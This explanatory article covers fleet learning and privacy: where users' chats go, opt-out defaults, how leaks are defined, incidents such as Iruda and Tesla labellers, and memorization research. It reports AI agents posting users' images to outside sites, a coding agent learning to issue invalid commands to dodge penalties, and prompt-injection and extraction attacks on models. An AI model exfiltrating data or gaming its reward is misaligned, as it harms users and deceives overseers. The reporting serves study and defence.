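# Fleet learning and the exposure of one user's behaviour to others

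## What fleet learning is and where users' data goes

Fleet learning means training one shared model on data from many users or devices and returning the improved model to all of them. The phrase comes from the car industry, where Tesla used it in the 2010s for driver-assistance software that improved using data recorded by every owner's vehicle. The practice has since become common in chat assistants, phone keyboards and programming tools. A company keeps an interaction log, a record of what each user typed, said, did, accepted or rejected. It selects and filters some of those logs into a training pool, trains the model on that pool, and releases the updated model to all users, including those who contributed no data.

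This raises two privacy questions. The first is how much other people can learn about any one contributor from the shared model. The second is who the custodian of the pooled data is, meaning the party that holds or controls it, owes duties over it and can be ordered to hand it over. Neither question has a single answer, because the same sentence can exist in several places at once, in different forms and under different people's control.

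Suppose Mara is one of 1,000,000 people who use a chat assistant whose maker trains on their conversations. The training pool includes 40 of her conversations, mostly about recipes and work emails. In one, she asks for help wording a note to the neighbour who will feed her cat, and the note includes the six-digit code to her front door. There are 1,000,000 possible six-digit codes, so a stranger making one blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of getting it right. That is the baseline for measuring any increase in the stranger's chances from using the shared model.

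### How a model learns from a log

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. At first its predictions are close to random. The training program compares each prediction with the token that followed in the text and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable.

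The gradient supplies the direction of the adjustment. For every weight, it gives the rate at which the model's error would change if that weight rose slightly. The program then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

In practice the program averages the gradients of a batch of examples before it updates the model. If Mara's note is in a batch of 1,000, one of the 1,000 terms in the average comes from it. A string the model could not have predicted, such as a door code, tends to produce a large term.

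Training runs in stages, and users' conversations mostly enter in the late stages. The most detailed outside account is the *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada conducted with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI did not let the investigators examine its systems, so their description of the training process relies largely on the company's statements and interviews with its staff.

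In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of words. More than 99 per cent of that dataset came from the public web. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller and more selective dataset to make the model a useful assistant, and OpenAI included a subset of people's conversations with ChatGPT at this stage. In one part of fine-tuning, human trainers write good answers for the model to imitate. In another, trainers rank several answers to the same prompt, and the program adjusts the model's weights to favour the kind they preferred.

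Feedback can also come from ordinary use, without anyone sitting down to give it. Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company turned those reactions into training data at a time when Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Suppose the designers want a suggestion to appear only when the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25 per cent. They can score an accepted suggestion at 0.75, a rejected one at −0.25 and silence at 0. The expected score of showing a suggestion is then

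0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p exceeds 25 per cent. Training moves the weights towards a higher average score. The production version used a more complicated reward, which also allowed for the size of the suggestion, and the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. The score itself carries almost no information about the programmer. But the program works out the gradient from the code that was in the editor at the time, so the code goes into training along with the keypress.

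### From one conversation to everyone's model

When Mara sends her note, her phone passes it to the company's servers, which store it with the reply. Such logs usually contain more than the text of the conversation. The October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists uploaded files, transcripts of spoken sessions, device identifiers and location among the data Google collects from users of its Gemini assistant. Google makes the location less precise before storing it with the chat, recording only an area of more than 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

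Most log entries are probably never used for training. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it trained on only a small subset of the conversations it collected, and that it first cut the link between each conversation and the user's account. That step removes Mara's account details but leaves the text unchanged, and a note to a neighbour may well contain her name and street.

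Filtering is meant to remove personal information from the text. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI used another company's tool to remove certain identifiers and told its human reviewers to leave out anything that might be personal information. The regulators found that the tool missed a lot of personal information, including opinions and personal characteristics, which can reveal someone's health or sexual orientation. OpenAI has since replaced the tool with its own. It also released a masking model called Privacy Filter to the public and uses a fine-tuned version internally. The public release was on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026).

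Privacy Filter looks for eight categories of text, including names, addresses, account numbers and "secrets" such as passwords. It might catch Mara's door code if the surrounding words make clear what the digits are. OpenAI reports that the model found about 98 per cent of the personal details in a standard test, but warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers or make mistakes when there is little context. If that rate held in real conversations, a pool containing a million such details would still contain about 20,000 after filtering, and Mara's code could easily be among them.

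The remaining data is used for training, and the new weights go out to every user. For chat assistants, this cycle has usually ended in a named release every few months, but it can be far shorter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop for Cursor's coding agent that takes about five hours. It gathers billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

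The loop can also spread unwanted habits. Cursor's engineers at first discarded sessions in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent was never penalized for doing so. It began issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

Fleet learning uses different records in keyboards and cars. A phone keyboard learns from the words people type and the suggestions they take. Google's Gboard does some of this by federated learning, in which the phone keeps the typing data and sends only computed changes to the model. Tesla collects video clips from the cameras of customers' cars if the owners have agreed to share them. It trains its driving software on clips from the whole fleet and installs the new version over the air. A household robot with a camera can supply recordings of rooms in the same way. Many of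 the people cameras record are not users, such as pedestrians who cross in front of a car, and they have no account or setting to change.

### Who is in the pool by default

Companies can generally train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company may train on conversations with ChatGPT unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented training on chats with its assistant, Claude, as a choice, which existing users had to make to keep using the product. But users who wanted to refuse had to uncheck a toggle labelled "You can help improve Claude", according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Google trains on a user's chats while a setting called Keep activity is on, though not on audio or live video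 unless the user separately allows it. In March 2025 the setting, which then had a different name, was on by default for adults.

Few people change such settings. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that by October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, only a negligible number of users in Canada had opted out. The regulators did not take this to mean that users were content, because until April 2024 anyone who opted out through the account settings also had to give up their chat history. They also doubted that many early users knew about the practice. Whether such a default amounts to consent is a question for data protection law.

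Opting out mostly affects future training. At OpenAI, it covers new conversations. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training, but its *How long do you store my data?* states that the data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. The choice also affects how long companies keep the text. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years. Otherwise, its standard period is 30 days. With Keep activity off, Google holds new chats for 72 hours. With it on, Google deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but chats that human reviewers have seen can stay for up to three years, detached from the account, even if the user deletes the originals.

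A careful user could miss some exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button stores the entire conversation for up to five years and makes it available for training. The company may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, whatever the user has chosen. At Google, if a user turns Keep activity off and then sends feedback, the feedback includes up to the last 24 hours of their chats. So Mara could refuse training and still make the door code available for it by sending feedback about a badly worded note to her neighbour.

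Business accounts have the opposite default. OpenAI does not train by default on data from its business products or from its API, which other companies use to build on its models. Anthropic has the same default for its commercial products, except when customers send feedback or otherwise agree, according to the business edition of its *Is my data used for model training?* BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* reports a similar default for Google Workspace accounts that an employer manages. If Mara had typed her note into a work account, it would probably have stayed out of the pool. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and editor actions unless Privacy Mode is on.

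### The four places where the data can sit

By the end of this process, Mara's door code may be on her device and in the company's log store, the training pool and the model's weights.

While the code is on her phone, only people who can unlock the phone or break into it could read it. Federated learning tries to keep the raw data on the phone, but how much the model changes computed from it reveal once they leave is an open question.

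The log store holds a readable copy under her account. An intruder or a curious employee could find the code by searching for her name, as they could at a cloud service that never trained a model. This is the clearest case of custody, since the company has the record and can look it up if a court orders it to. Retention periods matter a great deal because a company cannot hand over a chat it has really deleted.

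Contractors who review conversations may also see Mara's note. In the training pool, the note is no longer linked to her account, which gives some protection against a casual search but also makes the data harder for her to reach. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) records that OpenAI gives people access to personal information in its training datasets only where it can verify that the information relates directly and uniquely to them. A company can therefore control a pool that contains Mara's words but be unable, or at least unwilling, to identify them as hers.

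The weights are the only one of the four that every other user can query simply by using the product. They contain no entry for Mara. OpenAI states that its models do not store copies of their training data, which is true in the sense that there is no file to open. But researchers have repeatedly got language models to output passages of training text word for word, so the absence of a file does not show that the code is gone. Deleting the original does not change a model already trained on it. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tells customers that it removes shared data after a year but may go on using a model trained on it. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that making a trained model forget particular personal information is not currently feasible, so it instead blocks the information from appearing in answers and filters it out of future training. If the weights do hold Mara's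 code in some recoverable form, it is not at all clear that anyone with a copy of them also has custody of her data.

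## What counts as a leak from one user to another

Suppose a stranger asks the assistant for the code to Mara's front door and gets the right six digits. The assistant may not have learned the code from Mara's chats. The model could have made a lucky guess, or Mara's letting agent could have put the code on a public web page that the company used in pre-training. Whether this counts as a leak from her chats depends on what the assistant would have answered if she had never used it.

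A leak is therefore best defined as someone learning something about a user that they could not have learned if the training pool had left out that user's data. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. Under a rival account, privacy depends on whether information stays within the setting where people shared it, which gives different answers in some important cases.

### The same model without Mara

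Suppose the company trains its assistant twice, with the same web text, settings and random choices, but leaves Mara's 40 conversations out of the second run. A stranger then asks both models for her door code. If the first model gives the right code in 1 of every 100 answers and the second in 1 of every 1,000,000, her data has made the stranger 10,000 times more likely to succeed. If both models give it equally often, her chats leaked nothing, even if the answer looks alarming.

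The company has to leave out all 40 conversations, not only the one about the cat. If Mara also mentioned the code in another chat, a model trained without the cat conversation might still produce it, and the company could wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked. In practice, researchers plant artificial secrets in training data or train many small models, rather than retraining a large model a million times to check each user. Differential privacy turns the comparison into a formal limit on how much one user's data can affect the trained model.

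An older and stricter standard, proposed by the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977, was that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed in 2006 that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, someone who knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman could work out Gross's height from a table of average heights, even though nobody had measured Gross for the table.

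Dwork's best-known example appears in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), her textbook with Aaron Roth. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, so an insurer raises the premium of a man it knows to be a smoker. His premium would have risen by the same amount if he had refused to take part in the study. If 1,500 of the 10,000 smokers in the study fell ill, removing him would change the 15 per cent rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Dwork and Roth concluded that the study had not leaked information about him, though it may well have harmed him. It may also have helped him, if the finding made him give up smoking.

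Fleet learning produces a lot of knowledge of this kind. From a million people's chats, a model might learn that someone who asks how to word a note about feeding a cat is usually about to go away. A burglar could use that against Mara. By the comparison, this is not a leak, because the model would have learned the same thing from the other 999,999 users. So she could not have prevented it by opting out.

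### Information that stays in its setting

In a 2004 article and then in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people want information to flow in ways that suit the setting where they shared it, rather than not to flow at all. She called this contextual integrity. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but sending the same results to the patient's employer is plainly wrong, even though only the recipient has changed.

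Mara gives her neighbour the door code on the understanding that he will use it to feed the cat and tell nobody. She gives it to the assistant so that it can improve a sentence. Neither purpose clearly covers storing the note for years, showing it to a contractor or using it to adjust a model shared by a million people.

Brown, Lee and colleagues applied Nissenbaum's idea to language models in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). Whether a sentence is private depends on who wrote it, to whom and why, but a training program has access only to the text. They argued that neither filtering nor differential privacy could therefore guarantee privacy as most people understand it. They concluded that companies should train language models on text that people wrote for the public. Taken literally, that would rule out most fleet learning on private chats, even if the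 model never repeated a word of them.

At least in principle, someone can measure the difference between the two models without first settling what people are entitled to expect. Nissenbaum's test needs an agreed set of expectations, and those for chat assistants are only a few years old and still in dispute. But her test covers wrongs that do not depend on any difference between two models.

### Three invented cases

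Suppose Mara's apartment block has a shared gate, and 50 residents have typed its code into the assistant. If the company leaves any one resident's data out of training, the other 49 still supply the code and the model still reveals it to strangers. By the comparison, then, none of the 50 has suffered a leak. Yet a model is most likely to reveal this sort of secret, because models memorize repeated text more readily. It is clearly a leak by Nissenbaum's test, because the residents shared the code among themselves and outsiders now have it.

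The comparison could still work if it left out all 50 residents at once. But that requires knowing which 50 people share the secret, and a company with a million users' chats rarely knows this. Brown and colleagues saw this as a basic difficulty with language data, where a secret often belongs to a group and has no clear boundaries.

In the second case, the person exposed may not be a user. Mara asks the assistant how to support her friend Lena, who has just learned that she has multiple sclerosis and has not told her employer. Some months later, a colleague of Lena's gets the diagnosis out of the new model. The colleague would not have learned it without Mara's data, so Mara's chat is the cause. But the diagnosis is about Lena, and if she has never used the assistant, she has no data to leave out. Under a strict reading of the definition, there is then no leak. It makes more sense to extend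 the definition to anyone a user's data describes.

Lena has a clear complaint against the company under Nissenbaum's test. She might have one against Mara too, though asking for advice about a sick friend is normal. An adviser who keeps the conversation and learns from it is unusual. Lena also has no setting to opt out of training, though Mara does.

In the third case, the two tests disagree in the opposite direction. Tomas always swings wide at a bend near his house, where there used to be a pothole. He has the only car of its make in the village, so nearly all the fleet's clips of the bend come from him, and after an update every car of that make swings wide there. His data has visibly changed the shared model. A neighbour who knows that nobody else nearby owns such a car could work out that he drives that road a lot, but most people could work out nothing. How much leaks depends on what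 the observer already knows. The company cannot predict this, so a cautious version of the comparison counts any change in the model's behaviour as a possible leak.

Few people would call this a breach of contextual integrity. Anyone by the road could have watched Tomas take the bend, and he agreed to share clips to help the cars drive better. It would be different if the fleet had learned to slow down at the gate of an addiction clinic because he turned in there every Tuesday.

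### Iruda and the messages of 600,000 people

In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old college student on Facebook Messenger. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Scatter Lab had built it from private messages on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. People had given these messages to two of the company's earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love.

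Some of those people soon thought they recognized their own conversations. Choi, in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*, reported complaints that real names, bank account numbers and the names of account holders had come out unaltered. Asia Economy's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* added detailed addresses to the list. It also reported a claim that when some users told Iruda an ex-lover's pet name, Iruda answered in a tone similar to the ex-lover's. Scatter Lab said it had de-identified all the data it used for training.

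According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. Scatter Lab also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database. When a user wrote to its chatbot, Iruda, the chatbot replied with one of these messages.

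The names and account numbers very probably came from the response database, which was a readable copy of part of the pool, though the weights helped to choose the reply. If Scatter Lab had removed one woman's messages from the training data but left them in the database, Iruda could still have sent her words to a stranger. Removing them from the database would have left Iruda with no stored copy to send, whatever its weights contained. It is harder to tell where the ex-lover's tone came from, and it may have been a coincidence.

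Scatter Lab also leaked messages without any chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, it kept 1,431 KakaoTalk messages alongside its AI models on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The messages contained 22 first names, 34 locations, and people's gender and relationships. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the locations left out the district and neighbourhood, but Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, reports that they included both. This matters because a first name, a neighbourhood and mention of a boyfriend could be enough for an acquaintance to identify someone.

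In April 2021 the Commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents for each of the 600,000 users. As Jo describes, the violations included processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent and keeping the data of users who had closed their accounts. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the Commission decided that users could not have gathered from this phrase that their messages would end up in a chatbot. It therefore found that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. Nissenbaum would probably have reached the same result by much the same reasoning.

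Users who sued did better but waited longer. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently and that training Iruda was scientific research, which would have needed no consent. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reported awards of 100,000 won ($73) to 400,000 won for each affected user. Scatter Lab appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

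According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, the apps had consent from the users who submitted these chats but not from the people they had been talking to. Those other people were in Lena's position. There were probably at least as many of them as users, and many may never have heard of either app.

### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included images that people had put into ChatGPT. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reported 53 instances of agents posting such images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. Most of the images had been removed by then, but some were still online.

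The images came from the training pool. The agents had access to them because OpenAI uses anonymized user data for part of its training, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The agents had the files themselves and a way to send them out, so nobody had to extract the images from a trained model.

OpenAI had already removed the link between the images and user accounts and run the images through a version of its Privacy Filter. This is less reassuring for a photograph than for a note, since a face or a view from a window can identify someone without a name or an account number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reported that OpenAI cannot link the images back to user accounts. If so, it presumably cannot warn the people who uploaded them, because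 the step that stops an employee from looking up Mara's pictures would also stop the company from telling her that one of them was on the internet.

It is still unclear how serious the incident was. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) noted that 53 might be the number of images or the number of users, each with several images. It also said the users had agreed to training, whereas Mills wrote that they had not opted out. Mills's description is more accurate because the setting is on by default.

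The images meet one half of the comparison definition of a leak, because they would not have reached the hosting sites if their owners' data had been outside the pool. The other half requires someone to have learned something, and nobody has shown that any outsider opened the links. By Nissenbaum's test, the breach was complete as soon as an image reached the hosting site. OpenAI took a similar view, saying, "This is not an appropriate use of this data."

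### People inside the company

Contractors and employees see users' data because training often needs human judgement, for example to rank a chatbot's answers or mark where a pedestrian is in a video. Tom's Guide reported on this work in September 2026 in *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*, citing an investigation by the news site 404 Media.

A contractor who reads Mara's note learns her door code and perhaps her street. If he saw it only because the company was preparing it for training, he would not have learned these things without her data in the pool. The definition does not exempt people who work for the company, so this counts as a leak, even though no other user is involved and the trained model may never reveal what the note says. Whether it breaches contextual integrity depends on what Mara could reasonably expect. A sentence in a privacy notice may settle that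 legally, but many people who type into a chat window do not imagine that anyone will read their messages.

Tesla's case is more clearly a leak. Reuters reported in April 2023 that between 2019 and 2022 groups of Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars on the company's internal messaging system. Former employees described videos of crashes and one of a naked man walking up to a vehicle. Some of the staff were labellers, who marked objects in the images to teach the driving software to recognize them. Tesla had told customers that the recordings would stay anonymous, but seven former employees told Reuters that the program they used could show where a recording came from.

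The labellers were allowed to see the videos for their job. When they passed the videos around for amusement, the information stayed within the company and often within the same team. Only the terms on which it was shared had changed, but that was enough to make the flow wrong. The videos were in the training pool or on their way to it, but the leak did not involve the driving software that Tesla sent back to the fleet.

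### Stolen and open log stores

Many exposures of chats have nothing to do with training. A hacker stole a database of conversations from Muah.ai, a site where people create sexual chatbots. 404 Media's *Hacked 'AI Girlfriend' Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the prompts were linked to email addresses, many of which appeared to contain users' real names. Other companies have left data unsecured. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* describes a server holding 43 million messages and data from over 400,000 people, which anyone who knew its address could access. The image generator GenNomis left more than 95,000 files in an unprotected database, according to Tom's Guide's *AI image generator's data leak exposed thousands of prompts*.

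In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some people see the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. Users can also accidentally expose their own conversations by creating a share link without realizing that others might find it. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, mentions more than 370,000 conversations with the Grok assistant exposed through public links.

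A supplier may also hold part of the log store. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that an attack on the analytics company Mixpanel in November 2025 exposed limited profile data of some users of OpenAI's API.

In all these cases, a user who had refused training would have been just as exposed as one who had allowed it. The cases are serious privacy failures, far larger than the exposure of 53 images, but not leaks from fleet learning. Opting out of training helps only to the extent that it makes the company delete the logs sooner.

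### Memory and retrieval

Before a chat assistant answers, the surrounding software assembles a block of text for the model, called the context. It contains the user's question and the conversation so far. It may also contain memories, which are notes the assistant has saved from earlier conversations, and passages that a search program has retrieved from a database. The model can repeat any of this text without a change to its weights, so it is easy to mistake something from the context for something stored in the weights.

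If Mara's assistant saves "front door code" and six digits as a memory, the digits sit in readable form in the log store, under her account. The software should add them only to her own conversations, and if she deletes the memory, the next conversation starts without it. A leak from memory therefore usually requires another mistake or an attack, such as software that loads one user's notes into another's conversation, or an assistant that writes to outsiders while its owner's secrets are in its context. If training stores the digits in the model's weights, however, those weights are used in other people's conversations too, and deleting the memory doesn't remove the digits from them.

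An assistant of that second kind can reveal more than it appears to. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) placed random numbers in the contexts of eight commercial models and told the models to keep them secret. All eight refused to reveal the numbers when asked directly. The researchers then gave the models ordinary, unrelated tasks and trained a small separate model to predict the secret numbers from the answers. It predicted two-digit numbers correctly every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6, it also predicted four-digit numbers exactly 82 per cent of the time, compared with a one in 10,000 chance from blind guessing.

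Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leakage occurs because a model told to protect a number tends to avoid it. Someone who asks for many answers containing digits can then look for digits that are oddly rare. Across the eight models, the strength of this avoidance closely tracked the amount of leakage. A longer and more insistent instruction to keep the secret greatly increased the leakage. For Claude Opus 4.6, it raised the share of digits recovered from about 5 per cent to 64 per cent.

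The same method worked less well on memories in plain language. The attack tried to infer from routine answers whether a user's memories included, for example, a health condition or a financial event. It detected such a memory in about 64 per cent of the cases where there was one, but also falsely reported one in about 32 per cent of the cases where there was not. An attacker who planted instructions in a personal assistant's input did far better, recovering a complete US Social Security number from Claude Opus 4.6 in nearly three-quarters of trials.

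These experiments used artificial secrets. The attack on hidden numbers also requires a secret of known length and an instruction that names what the model must protect. Still, a door code that Mara has told her assistant to guard would meet both conditions. Leaving her chats out of the training pool would not protect the code, so by the comparison this is not a leak from fleet learning either.

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, show how easily an observer can mistake details already in the conversation for leaks from training. They tested three older open models trained on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and tried to get them to disclose real contact details over ten-turn conversations. They counted a detail as a leak from training only if it was absent from the context when the model produced it. This rule excluded between 29 and 53 per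 cent of the apparent leaks, because the attacker's messages or the earlier conversation had already supplied those details.

The two sources also interact, so what a stranger can get out of the weights depends partly on how the company has built the product around them. When the software added retrieved encyclopedia passages to the context, the models disclosed less of their training data. Most of this reduction seems to come from having extra text of any kind, since random passages achieved much of it. But with retrieval on, the models disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as much when the software kept the conversation history as when it cleared the history after each turn.

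### How much has come through the weights

No public count sorts privacy incidents by the place where the data got out. Mireshghallah and Li come closest with a list of five types:

- a model repeats its training data;
- chats get out through the provider, by a breach or by consent that users did not understand;
- an assistant or agent passes on what is in its context;
- a model infers personal details from harmless-looking text;
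- a model gathers scattered public facts about one person.

Only the first type requires the weights to have stored anyone's data. Yet in a classification of 1,322 research papers from 2016 to 2025, 92 per cent dealt with memorized training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. This figure describes what researchers study, not how often each type happens.

Almost none of the documented incidents came through the model's weights. Iruda's replies came from a response database, and Scatter Lab published the GitHub messages itself. OpenAI's agents and Tesla's employees took files from the training pool. At Muah.ai and the companion apps, the leaks came from stored logs. The closest to an exception may be a case Business Insider reported in January 2023, in which an Amazon lawyer had warned staff about ChatGPT answers that closely matched internal material. But ChatGPT had been out for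 less than two months, and its model had learned mostly from older text, so employees' chats are an unlikely source.

That does not make the weights safe, because this kind of leak is unusually hard to notice. A stolen database turns up for sale, and any researcher who scans for open servers can find one. If a model gives a stranger a real address, he will probably assume that the model made it up. He has no original to compare it with, and Mara never sees the answer. The company could check more easily, but it would have to search for its users' text in billions of answers. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* states that the company trains its models further to make them less likely to repeat training data. This should reduce the number of leaks, but researchers then have to attack the models deliberately to learn what the weights still contain, because ordinary use reveals little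 about it.

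## How much a trained model repeats from its training data

A model has memorized a training example when it has stored that particular example, not just patterns common to many. Extraction means getting the model to output text or images from its training data. A model can memorize Mara's door code without anyone managing to extract it, and researchers disagree partly because some measure one and draw conclusions about the other.

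### Why a model stores rare strings

General knowledge of English is enough to predict most tokens in Mara's note. After "please feed the cat twice a", for example, "day" is an easy guess. The six digits of the code follow no pattern, so the model can only get better at predicting them by linking them to the words around them.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented job applications. They fine-tuned small models to produce each applicant's portal number, which was determined from six details in the file by a rule the text never stated. The rule ranged from a small lookup table to a formula too hard for the models to find. When a model could learn the rule, it worked out the numbers and memorized almost none of them, but otherwise it linked each number to the applicant's name and application ID. A door code is an extreme case of the second situation, because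 it follows no rule that a model could learn.

Even a small model can repeat its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a network with about 600,000 weights on 5 megabytes of financial news, to which they had added a single sentence containing a social security number. The network was much smaller than the text, so it could not have stored all of it. They also stopped training before the network began to do worse on unseen text, which is the usual sign that a model is memorizing its examples. Even so, when they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number. The network may have been trained on the sentence more than once, however, since training often passes over the same data several times.

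### Three ways to define memorization

The simplest test is for verbatim memorization. A researcher gives the model the words that came just before a passage in the training data, has it choose the most probable token at each step, and checks whether it reproduces the passage exactly. Some studies also accept near-copies that differ by a few tokens.

Chat products usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Probabilistic memorization therefore measures how likely the model is to produce the passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If that probability is p, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n attempts is

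1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the model gives Mara's code in 1 of every 100 answers. A stranger who asks 300 times will see it three times on average, and has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other codes, hardly any wrong code will come up twice, so the stranger can probably tell which code is real.

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) counts an example as counterfactually memorized if a model trained on it completes it correctly and a model trained without it does not. The definition of a leak uses the same comparison, but leaves out everything a user contributed rather than one example. In practice, Pappu and colleagues used a single control model that had seen none of the test examples.

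### The exposure score

A company that wants to test its own model doesn't know which real secrets are in the training pool. It can instead plant canaries, artificial secrets that it puts into the training data to measure how strongly the model memorizes them. Carlini and colleagues proposed a score for this, which they called exposure. The researcher lists every possible secret of the same form, ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and finds the place of the true one:

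exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are 1,000,000 possible codes for Mara's door. If the model ranks hers first, the exposure is

log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1) ≈ 19.9 bits

which is the highest score possible. If hers is in 1,000th place, the exposure is

log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

Each extra bit halves the number of codes a burglar working down the model's list would have to try. At 10 bits he would need 1,000 attempts, which might be feasible at an unwatched keypad.

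A model that has learned nothing about a planted code, or canary, is equally likely to rank it anywhere, so half of all such canaries score above 1 bit by chance. A low score for one canary therefore means very little, and researchers usually plant dozens or more.

The true code can get a high exposure score even if the model is unlikely to output it, because it ranks first whenever the other 999,999 codes are even less likely. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) therefore report exposure and successful recovery separately in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, a nine-digit canary ranked first among a billion possible numbers. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit.

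The score also works for data other than text, as long as researchers can list the alternatives. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that learn to predict people's movements from location records much like those a fleet of cars or phones could supply.

### The early extraction studies

Carlini and colleagues also extracted real credit card numbers from a model trained on Enron emails. They then used their method to limit the exposure of users' data in Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish an email. Google had trained Smart Compose on millions of users' messages and offered its suggestions to other users. It is one of the few commercial examples of fleet learning with a published memorization test.

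In 2021 Carlini and other researchers extracted training text, including contact details, from OpenAI's GPT-2 using only prompts. According to a summary by Khaderi and colleagues, a 2023 study by Carlini and others found that the amount of extractable text grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and prompt length. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore adds about as much extractable text as going from 1 to 10.

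Those experiments used models that only continued a text. A chat model is trained further to answer questions, and in 2023 it was unclear whether this training removed memorized text or only made it less likely to appear. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues described an unusual request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style. Most of the output was nonsense, but a small fraction was word-for-word pre-training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), ChatGPT produced training data 150 times as often under this attack as in normal use. Its ordinary answers were therefore a poor guide to what its weights contained. But the extracted text came from pre-training, and the result did not show that anyone could extract other users' chats.

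### When a match is evidence of memory

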